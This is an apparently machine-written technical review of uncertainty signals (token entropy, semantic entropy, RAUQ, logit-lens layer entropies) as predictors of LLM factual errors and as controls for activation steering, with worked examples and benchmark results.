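# Model uncertainty as a predictor of factual errors and as a control signal for activation steering

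## What are uncertainty signals and activation steering?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The output tends to read fluently whether or not it is true, and researchers usually call the fluent but false parts hallucinations. They try to reduce hallucinations without retraining the model in two lines of research. In one, they look for an uncertainty signal, a number computed from the model that should rise when the model is less sure. In the other, called activation steering, they edit the numbers inside the network as it runs to push the output toward some behaviour, such as truthfulness.

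Combining uncertainty signals with activation steering is an obvious idea because steering usually applies the same strength at every word, although most words in an answer carry little factual risk. A signal that rose just before mistakes would show where the benefit of steering outweighs its drawbacks. Obule (2026) tested this approach in *Preemptive Hallucination Control in LLMs Using Representation Engineering with Uncertainty Aware Steering*, a master's thesis from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and described the combination as still poorly understood.

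### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings that are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that still serves as a teaching example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Its largest version turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers. As Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, set out the arithmetic, each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

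h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + what the layer computes

Part of that computation happens in attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The hidden state, or h, is the vector that a layer holds for one token position. "Activations" is a looser term for any of these internal numbers.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the total of the exponentiated scores, which produces the next-token distribution, a list of probabilities that sum to one. Steering works earlier in the network, where each layer adds its output to the hidden state. Anyone with access to the running network can add another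 vector between two layers, and every later layer then computes with the altered sum.

### Entropy

The most common uncertainty signal is the spread of the next-token distribution. Entropy measures it as

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose one token has probability 0.7, three others have 0.1 each, and the rest have none. With natural logarithms, 0.7 × log 0.7 is −0.25 and 0.1 × log 0.1 is −0.23, so the entropy is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23, or 0.94 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If one token had all the probability, the entropy would be zero. If the four tokens shared it equally, the entropy would be 1.39.

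The maximum entropy depends on the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens it is log 32,000, about 10.4 nats, which a model would reach only by giving every token the same probability. Obule divides the entropy by this maximum to make models with different vocabularies comparable, which gives 0.09 for the example. That looks very small for a distribution whose most likely token has a probability of only 0.7. Such small values are fine for ranking tokens, but they can matter a good deal when a formula multiplies something by them.

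Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, so it can be high even when no fact is in doubt. After "The Eiffel Tower stands in", for example, a model may split probability between "Paris", "the" and "central", which raises the entropy even though each can continue the sentence truthfully.

Signals also differ in how much text they cover, which affects when they are available. Token-level entropy gives one number per position and is available during generation. Answer-level signals, such as the average entropy over an answer or its total log-probability (the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities), are available only once the answer is complete. Other signals include semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among several sampled answers; attention-based uncertainty, which is computed from how attention heads spread their weight over earlier tokens; and Mahalanobis distance,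 which measures how far a hidden state lies from the average of a reference set, relative to that set's spread.

### Reading the middle layers

Entropy as defined so far belongs to the model's output. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a way to get a distribution out of the middle of the network too, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. The trick, which he named the logit lens, is to treat an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one:

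p(layer l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

Here norm is the final normalisation, W is the output matrix, and h(l) is the hidden state after layer l. The entropy of p(layer l) is an uncertainty signal for that layer.

In GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave guesses of the right part of speech, and the guesses then improved until they settled on the final output, often well before the last layer. In one passage, where "model with 175" should continue with "billion", the top guess at one stage was "million", and the final output was a comma. The lens captures only some of the information in the hidden states, according to the post.

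*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed a trained alternative. The logit lens may fail partly because layers represent the same feature differently, so the output matrix decodes earlier layers incorrectly. High entropy at a middle layer can therefore mean either that the model does not yet favor one token or that the lens decodes that layer poorly.

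### Questions with known answers

Researchers need answers already labelled true or false to test whether any such signal predicts factual errors. Two benchmarks are common in this work.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out common misconceptions, for example about the effects of cracking your knuckles. Most steering studies use MC1, a multiple-choice version in which each question has one correct answer among about five options on average. The model scores a point if it gives the correct answer the highest total log-probability.

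*CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) collected about 13,000 true and false claims from crowdworkers. One true claim is that Harry Potter can teach classes in broomstick flying, and a false one is that a person can drive from La Jolla to New York City in under two hours. Obule recasts 1,371 such claims as two-option questions, so guessing gets about half of them right.

TruthfulQA is a hard test for any signal that comes from the model's own probabilities, because Lin and colleagues aimed for false answers that are likely in human-written text. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, also reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a new version and recommended a two-option format to reduce the risk that models pick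 the odd one out. Most steering results predate the new version or don't use it. Comparing one model with and without steering partly controls for this flaw, though a steering vector could conceivably raise the score by making the model more likely to pick the odd one out.

### Probes

With labelled answers, a researcher can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state or another internal vector and predicts a property such as correctness. Li and colleagues used the simplest kind, which computes sigmoid(θ · x) for an internal vector x. It multiplies each entry of x by a learned weight from θ and adds the products, and the sigmoid function maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

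They trained one probe for every attention head in LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 5,918 pairs of a TruthfulQA question and a candidate answer. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best one, on a head in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. A probe's estimate that an answer is wrong counts as an uncertainty signal under the definition above. Unlike entropy, a probe needs labels, and its accuracy on other kinds of question has to be measured separately.

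### Ranking and calibration

The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Take six answers, ranked by entropy:

| Entropy | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | wrong |
| 1.2 | wrong |
| 1.0 | right |
| 0.6 | right |
| 0.4 | wrong |
| 0.3 | right |

Pairing each of the three wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives nine pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The other two pairs both include the wrong answer with entropy 0.4, which is a confident error.

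AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all six entropies by ten doesn't change it. Calibration depends on the values themselves. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right. A model can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but it is very poorly calibrated.

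The difference matters for steering because a rule that multiplies by the signal, or compares it with a fixed threshold, depends on the signal's size. The share of items that are wrong also matters, and AUROC does not depend on it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tokens are factually wrong, and a threshold flags 70% of those and 25% of the others, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.8 permits. The threshold flags 35 wrong tokens and nearly 240 right ones. A person reviewing flagged tokens might accept that ratio, but a system that edits the model at every flagged token would mostly be editing where nothing was wrong.

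### Steering vectors

Activation steering for truthfulness goes back largely to two papers from 2023. In one, Li and colleagues presented a method they named inference-time intervention. The other, *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues, gave its name to a wider field. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides this field into two steps: representation reading, which locates a concept in the network, and representation control, which modifies the internal state to change the output.

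The construction starts from contrast. A researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, for instance one that asks for truthful answers and one that asks for untruthful ones, and records the hidden states at the same layer and position. Much of what the two prompts have in common cancels when one state is subtracted from the other. In Obule's notation the steering vector is

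v = h⁺ − h⁻

with h⁺ from the truthful prompt and h⁻ from the untruthful one. Zou and colleagues also describe a version that pools many such differences, typically from 5 to 128 examples, and keeps the direction along which they vary most. During inference the steering vector goes into the hidden state by plain addition:

h̃ = h + αv

The constant α is the base strength. In a toy model with two numbers per hidden state, if h⁺ is (2, 1) and h⁻ is (1, 3), then v is (1, −2). With α = 0.1, a hidden state of (5, 5) becomes (5.1, 4.8), which the later layers then process.

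Steering is static if v and α stay the same at every token. Zou and colleagues saw a possible weakness in this, because static steering ignores the input. Their alternative, the contrast vector, recomputes the direction for each input by running it under both prompts. They found this considerably stronger, but it requires more computation. They also tried a rule that adds or subtracts v depending on which way the hidden state already points. Steering methods have therefore responded to the model's state since the field began, and uncertainty is one particular signal for them to respond to.

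The steering strength, α, has to be chosen carefully. Li and colleagues steered 48 attention heads in LLaMA-7B at different strengths and scored the answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. The score rose and then fell as α grew. At high strengths the model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. At the setting they chose, using 5% of the questions to find the directions, the score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. The gain was larger on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, where the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. But steering also made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average loss from 2.16 to 2.48. This side effect is the best argument for steering selectively, since a method that steered only where it helped could in principle keep the gain and avoid some of the damage.

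Values of α from different papers are not comparable. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the activations along the steering direction and choose 15. Obule multiplies the steering vector itself by α, which is 0.15 by default.

### Three uses of uncertainty in steering

Uncertainty can set the strength of steering. Uncertainty-scaled steering replaces the constant α with a value α(t) for each token t, computed from the base strength and the signal at that token, usually so that steering gets stronger as uncertainty rises. Uncertainty can also act as a gate that keeps the strength fixed and turns on steering only when the signal crosses a threshold, either at single tokens or once for a whole question. Researchers can also target uncertainty itself by looking for a steering vector that lowers entropy, in the hope that a less uncertain model is also more accurate.

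These uses have different requirements. Scaling needs a signal that identifies which tokens to steer within an answer, and the signal's size must be meaningful as well as its rank. A gate needs only a yes-or-no signal, but someone has to choose the threshold, and the false alarms in the example of 1,000 tokens become unnecessary interventions. Of the three uses, only lowering entropy assumes that reducing uncertainty makes the model more accurate. Suppose the wrong token has probability 0.5 and the correct token has 0.4. Steering either one to 0.9 lowers entropy by the same amount.

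### Detection and control

A signal that is good enough to flag an answer may still be useless for deciding how to change it. Similarly, Zou and colleagues pointed out that what works for reading a concept from hidden states may not work for controlling it. They treat a detector's accuracy as evidence of correlation only. Showing that some internal activity causes a behaviour requires stimulating or suppressing that activity and comparing the result with a baseline.

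Li and colleagues reported a gap of about 40 percentage points between how accurately a probe could classify answers as true or false and how often LLaMA-7B generated a true answer. They interpreted the gap as a sign that the network holds information that does not reach its output. That seems plausible, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because classifying given answers is easier than writing a true one, and random guessing would already classify half of them correctly.

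Their next, more telling experiment steered LLaMA-7B along the direction defined by a probe's weights, the one that best separates true answers from false ones. This raised the combined score from 30.5% to 34.8%, compared with 31.2% for a random direction and 42.3% for the direction from the average false activation to the average true one. Each direction was used at its own best strength, so a poor choice of α is unlikely to explain the difference. The result covers only one small model on one benchmark, but there the direction learned for detection gave little more than a third of the gain from the difference between averages.

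Unlike a probe, entropy provides no direction for steering. It is a single number, while an edit to a hidden state has to specify thousands. Entropy can be used to decide whether to steer and how strongly, but the direction has to come from the steering vector. If that vector points the wrong way for a given question, even a perfect error detector will only cause it to be applied more strongly. And if a detector correctly flags the chosen answer to a five-option question as wrong, the flag doesn't indicate which of the other four is right.

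## How well does uncertainty in the output separate wrong answers from right ones?

On short factual questions, the better uncertainty signals usually reach AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.85. That is much better than guessing, but many wrong answers still get lower uncertainty scores than right ones. A measure that does well on one set of questions can do poorly on another. The measures differ mainly in how many times the model has to run and in whether they measure uncertainty about wording or about meaning.

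### Scores from a single answer

The signals that take the least compute reuse probabilities the model has already calculated, so they need no extra generation. They include mean token entropy, answer log-probability, and top-token probability, which is the probability of the most likely next token. A low top-token probability counts as uncertainty.

Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. Their product is 0.29, so the answer's log-probability is log 0.29, or −1.23. Dividing that by the number of tokens and exponentiating gives a length-normalised probability of 0.73. Its inverse, 1.36, is the perplexity.

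Suppose the model adds eight tokens to the same answer, each with probability 0.9, without changing any facts. The answer's log-probability falls to −2.08, which makes the answer look less certain, but its length-normalised probability rises to 0.84, which makes it look more certain.

The better choice depends on the task. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compares all of these scores on the same answers. For GPT-4o-mini on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the answer probability had an AUROC of 0.53, the length-normalised version 0.79 and mean token entropy 0.85. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, length normalisation lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.69.

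### Semantic entropy and agreement among samples

One answer can have many wordings, and token probabilities spread over all of them. Semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, put the same question to a model ten times, with random sampling so that the answers could differ. A language model or a smaller entailment model then judged whether one answer implies another. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up together. The entropy formula then runs over clusters:

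SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

In the simplest version, P(C) is the share of samples in cluster C. If ten answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning, and reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.30 nats, if all ten have different meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might name one variant of a protein in some samples and a different variant in others. If the model repeats a misconception in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer repeated in all ten.

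Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as different. The models tested (LLaMA 2, Falcon and early Mistral versions) are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested three newer open models and reports AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

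Clustering can also fail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a digital television service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put these in different clusters and wrongly flagged the answer.

Sampling agreement uses the same samples but compares each one with the answer the model gave. If ten samples form clusters of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, agreement is 60% when that answer has the most common meaning and 10% when it has the rarest. Semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases because it measures uncertainty about the question, whichever answer the model gave.

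These measures take a lot of computation. With ten extra samples, semantic entropy needs up to 55 pairwise comparisons on top of the ten generations. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised the time per answer on Llama-3.1 8B from 1.16 to 6.40 seconds. A system could run the sampling once per question to decide whether to steer, but repeating it at every token would be far too slow for most purposes.

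### Stated confidence

A prompt can also ask the model how confident it is, which takes one further generation. Chauhan and colleagues used a scale with six levels from 0 to 1. They also tested P(True), where a prompt presents the question with the model's answer and asks whether the answer is true or false, and the score is the probability of the token "True".

P(True) had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in all 20 short-answer comparisons, which covered four models and five datasets. The AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. Part of the difference may come from ties, since stated confidence used a six-level scale, which gives many right and wrong answers the same score.

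*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found that, averaged over five models, both token probability and uncertainty about meaning separated right from wrong answers better than confidence expressed in language on every dataset. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether stated or token-based confidence is better, and shows that the result can change with how a study measures the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. Some of these studies compare calibration rather than how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

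### Mahalanobis distance and RAUQ

Researchers have also scaled steering by two measures that read the network's internal numbers but produce a score for the generated text. One is Mahalanobis distance. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) gives it as

MD = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average hidden state of a reference set. Here Σ is a matrix, the covariance, that records how much each entry varies and how entries vary together. Suppose a hidden state has two independent entries with variances 4 and 1, and lies 2 away from the average on both. Its distance is 4/4 + 4/1, or 5, so the same deviation counts four times as much on the entry that normally varies less.

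In that benchmark, h is an average over all generated tokens. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead computes a distance at every token and then averages the distances. Both calculations take little compute once someone has collected the reference set and estimated μ and Σ. But because the distance measures how unusual a hidden state is, a true statement on a topic that is rare in the reference set could still score as highly uncertain.

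Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification (RAUQ) combines token probability with attention. Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The model answered that it was a falcon, but the right answer was gloves and a dagger. One attention head in the 29th layer put fairly high weight on the preceding token throughout the answer except at "falcon", where the weight fell sharply.

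RAUQ picks, in each layer, the head that gives the preceding token the most weight on average. It then computes a confidence for each token i after the first:

c(i) = w · p(i) + (1 − w) · a(i) · c(i − 1)

Here p(i) is the token's probability, and a(i) is the attention weight on the preceding token. The constant w balances the two parts (0.2 for models without instruction tuning). Suppose w is 0.2 and a token has probability 0.9, while its predecessor had a confidence of 0.5. If the attention weight is 0.8, the token's confidence c(i) is 0.18 + 0.32, or 0.50. If the attention weight is 0.1, the confidence is 0.22, although the probability is still 0.9. RAUQ averages −log c(i) over the answer and takes the highest result among the middle layers.

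RAUQ added 0.3% to the running time. Vazhentsev and colleagues scored it mainly by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are removed. A PRR of 0 is chance and 1 is ideal, so the values are not comparable with AUROCs, for which chance is 0.5. On Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413 over twelve datasets of question answering, summarisation and translation. The average fell to 0.330 without the attention weights and to 0.388 without the link to the previous token's confidence. Most of the errors that RAUQ missed on TruthfulQA were common misbeliefs.

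The published version of RAUQ needs a finished answer because it chooses its attention heads by averaging over all the tokens. But fixing one head per layer in advance gave almost the same average PRR (0.394, compared with 0.395), so it seems feasible to run RAUQ token by token during generation.

### How the measures compare

Chauhan and colleagues compared most of these measures on the same answers from fairly recent models. They used 1,000 questions from each short-answer dataset and ten samples per question. Gemini-2.5-Flash graded the answers against reference answers, and two human annotators who checked 400 of its grades agreed with 98.8% and 96.2% of them. The table gives the AUROCs for the larger model from each company. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts.

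| Measure | SimpleQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | SimpleQA, GPT-4o | HotpotQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | HotpotQA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Exact agreement among samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

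Mean token entropy barely separates wrong answers from right ones for Gemini-2.5-Pro on SimpleQA, but it is among the best measures for GPT-4o on the same questions, so a steering rule tuned to token entropy on one model may not work on another. For all four models in the study, semantic entropy did at least as well as mean token entropy on SimpleQA but worse on HotpotQA.

Ties are a plausible explanation for the HotpotQA result. The models got about 90% or more of those questions right, so in many cases all ten samples probably had the same meaning, which makes the semantic entropy exactly 0. If 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones tied at 0, the AUROC would be at most about 0.69, even if entropy separated the rest perfectly. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, counting exact matches gave an AUROC of 0.76 on the same questions, so the samples contained information that the clustering discarded. These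 HotpotQA figures are less precise than the SimpleQA ones because only about 60 of the 1,000 answers were wrong.

A measure that ranked answers well could still be poorly calibrated. Chauhan and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and computed its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. On SimpleQA with GPT-4o, mean token entropy tied for the best AUROC in the table, but its calibration error was 0.50. The test is slightly unfair because rescaled entropy was not meant to be a probability of being right, but poor calibration is still a problem for anyone who multiplies a steering vector by it.

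Chauhan and colleagues trained classifiers on all the uncertainty measures together, using up to 700 labelled answers from each short-answer dataset. The best classifier beat the best single measure in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset, though often by only 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC, and its calibration error never exceeded 0.06. Combining only the measures that come from a single answer helped little.

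Wrong claims are harder to separate from right ones in longer texts. For paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms, the researchers split each response into about 32 claims and scored each claim separately. A form of sampling agreement, the average probability that other samples imply the claim, had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.61 for stated confidence.

### Answer length and faulty labels

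These figures are reliable only if the answers were labeled correctly as right or wrong. Many earlier studies labeled them with ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap using the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. The usual version balances how much of the reference appears in the answer against how much of the answer appears in the reference. If the reference is one word and a correct answer has n words, the score is 2/(n + 1). A common threshold of 0.3 therefore marks such an answer wrong if it has six or more words. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.5, which marks it wrong if it has four or more.

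*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the method of labelling answers as right or wrong can matter. It tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three sets of roughly 3,600 to 4,150 questions each, with labels from ROUGE-L and from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the judge's. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the ROUGE-L score, the drop is 31%. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama, both measures changed little, and on trivia questions both scored higher with the judge's labels.

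In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that labelling errors unrelated to the uncertainty score add noise, and at worst pull the AUROC toward 0.5, without favouring any measure. But if both the labels and the score depend on answer length, the ranking of measures shifts systematically. A score that rises with length gets credit for detecting errors when it flags long correct answers that were mislabelled as wrong.

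Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven methods of labelling answers as right or wrong, on four models and four datasets. Answer length alone looked competitive at detecting errors when the labels came from word overlap, but it came last when language models judged correctness. Of the seven labelling methods, the language model judges agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers.

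*The Illusion of Progress*, which used different models and prompts, found length more useful than that. Even with the judge's labels, the average length of the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. The judge also counted refusals as errors, and refusals are often longer than short answers, so some of length's apparent success may come from detecting refusals. Either way, a new uncertainty signal should outperform answer length before anyone credits it with detecting false statements.

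Answer length also affects whether it is better to average token scores or sum them. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the average in RAUQ with a sum, the PRR on TruthfulQA, where answers could run to 128 tokens, fell from 0.364 to 0.035. On MMLU, where the model could generate at most three tokens, the sum did better than the average (0.658 against 0.549).

### Why a whole answer can be easier to score than a token

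All these evaluations label whole answers or claims, so they don't measure how well a signal identifies the wrong tokens within an answer. Uncertainty-scaled steering requires identifying those tokens, which is likely to be harder than identifying wrong answers or claims.

A model can assign high probability to most of a wrong answer once it has started writing it. Suppose it has to name an inventor and splits its probability between two surnames, each several tokens long. The distribution over the first token has high entropy. If the model picks the first token of the wrong surname, the remaining tokens follow with probability near 1, because they complete that name correctly. Most of the wrong tokens then look certain, and only the first clearly shows the model's uncertainty. For this reason, Vazhentsev and colleagues carry confidence over from token to token in RAUQ.

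Sampling whole answers and clustering them by meaning can also separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording, because different phrasings of the same fact fall into the same cluster. Single tokens usually can't be clustered this way because they have no meaning on their own.

Averaging uncertainty over an answer's tokens also helps separate wrong answers from right ones. Suppose token entropies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0.5 in right answers and 0.7 in wrong ones. The entropy of one token then gives an AUROC of only 0.56. Averaging over 20 independent tokens reduces the standard deviation to 0.22 and raises the AUROC to 0.74. Real token entropies are neither normal nor independent, so the actual gain is probably smaller. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports one comparison that fits this pattern, with an AUROC of 0.48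 for a score based on the maximum token probability, 0.69 for mean token entropy and 0.71 for perplexity.

A steering rule that acts at each token gets less of this benefit. In the 20-token example, its signal would score 0.56 at the start, and the rule would have to intervene in most of the answer before the averaged signal scored 0.74.

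## Do signals inside the layers track factual errors?

Signals inside the layers track factual errors when a trained classifier combines many of them. On short factual questions, classifiers that use next-token distributions from every layer reach AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.94. The entropy of any single layer predicts errors less well, and the best layer differs between models and question sets. Steering usually edits a middle layer, so a signal from that layer or an earlier one would be available in time to control the edit.

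### Why the logit lens is less dependable at early layers

The final hidden state is the state after layer l plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens treats those additions as zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that if the additions are far from zero on average, the lens omits a shift that the model makes on nearly every input.

Suppose the lens gives two candidate tokens logits of 2 and 0 at a middle layer, and the later layers always add 2 to the second logit. The lens shows probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.37 nats. Including that 2 makes the tokens equally likely and raises the entropy to 0.69 nats. At earlier layers, the lens leaves out more of these additions, so its entropy can be further off.

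Layers that are further apart also differ more in how they represent features, which adds to the decoding errors at early layers. The tuned-lens paper measured how the entries of the hidden state vary together, and found that this changes steadily with depth and often sharply at the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a very small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by 0.0068 bits.

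*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens as highly informative in the final third of a network but prone to high entropy in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top tokens at early layers were mostly not among the thousand most frequent tokens. This is probably just because most of the vocabulary is outside that thousand, so a nearly random choice of token would give the same result.

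The tuned lens corrects each hidden state with a learned matrix and a learned constant before decoding it. Training adjusts both to bring the decoded distribution close to the model's final output, so it needs no labels for right and wrong answers. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a correction trained to match the final output may hide what the layer itself computes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the tuned lens made intermediate states slightly harder to read on four of six models.

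A badly decoded distribution can still help to detect errors. If wrong answers regularly produce unusual values at layer 5, a classifier can use that pattern whatever the values mean. But a rule that steers harder when entropy is high relies on high entropy meaning that the model is unsure.

### Entropy at three points in every layer

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, built an error detector entirely from layer-wise entropy. In each layer, a feed-forward network follows the attention heads and seems to hold much of the model's stored knowledge. The hidden state after layer l is the running total

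x(l) = x(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output and m(l) the feed-forward output. TriLens applies the logit lens separately to a(l), m(l) and x(l), and keeps only the entropy of each distribution. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so an answer becomes 96 numbers.

The idea is that attention and stored knowledge often favour the same token when an answer is correct, so all three distributions should sharpen with depth. When they favour different tokens, the entropies may stay higher or fall less steadily. However, a(l) and m(l) are not next-token predictions on their own. The lens also rescales each of them to a standard size, so an attention output that barely changes the running total can give as sharp a distribution as one that dominates it. Yang and colleagues claim only that these entropies are useful for diagnosis.

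A small neural network, trained on answers labelled correct or hallucinated, turns the numbers into a score for the whole answer. The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with the TriviaQA, HotpotQA, HaluEval and SQuAD2.0 datasets. HaluEval supplies hallucinated answers, and SQuAD2.0 includes questions that can't be answered from the accompanying passage. The researchers generally sampled 10,000 examples per dataset, half of them hallucinated, and used 80% for training.

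TriLens's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the same answers, perplexity scored 0.53 to 0.75 and length-normalised entropy 0.59 to 0.74. TriLens scored highest in every combination except Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.81 and a classifier trained directly on hidden states scored 0.83.

Single layers did much worse. The table gives the best single-layer AUROC for the entropy of the running total, with layers numbered from 1.

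| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.63 (layer 22) | 0.73 (layer 11) | 0.70 (layer 2) |
| SQuAD2.0 | 0.73 (layer 5) | 0.75 (layer 12) | 0.75 (layer 3) |
| HotpotQA | 0.76 (layer 28) | 0.86 (layer 32) | 0.79 (layer 41) |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 (layer 28) | 0.83 (layer 32) | 0.80 (layer 41) |

On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the best layer was the last or the one before it. At the last layer the logit lens reproduces the model's output distribution, so for Qwen and Llama no single earlier layer beat ordinary output entropy on these questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the signal appears in earlier layers when a question comes with a supporting text. SQuAD2.0 fits this explanation, but HotpotQA, which they also class as having a supporting text, peaks at the end. Gemma's peaks at layers 2 and 3 are hard to interpret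 as doubt about a fact, because the model has done very little computation by then and the lens is least reliable there. They may instead reflect a consistent difference between the text of right and wrong answers.

The best single layer averages 0.76 over the 12 combinations. A classifier that uses the running total's entropy at all layers averages 0.87. Adding the attention entropies raises this to 0.90, and adding the feed-forward entropies instead raises it to 0.89. Using all three averages 0.91 and was best in each of the 12 combinations. Adding a measure of disagreement between the attention and feed-forward distributions improved the average by only 0.001. Feeding a logistic regression three copies of the running total's entropies gave almost the same result as one copy, so the gain from using three entropies doesn't come just from having more inputs.

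Scores were lower in a separate set of control runs, where the neural network averaged 0.87 and logistic regression 0.88. In the main results, the network was about three points ahead. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so 0.91 may be somewhat optimistic. The detector transferred fairly well, averaging 0.85 when Yang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

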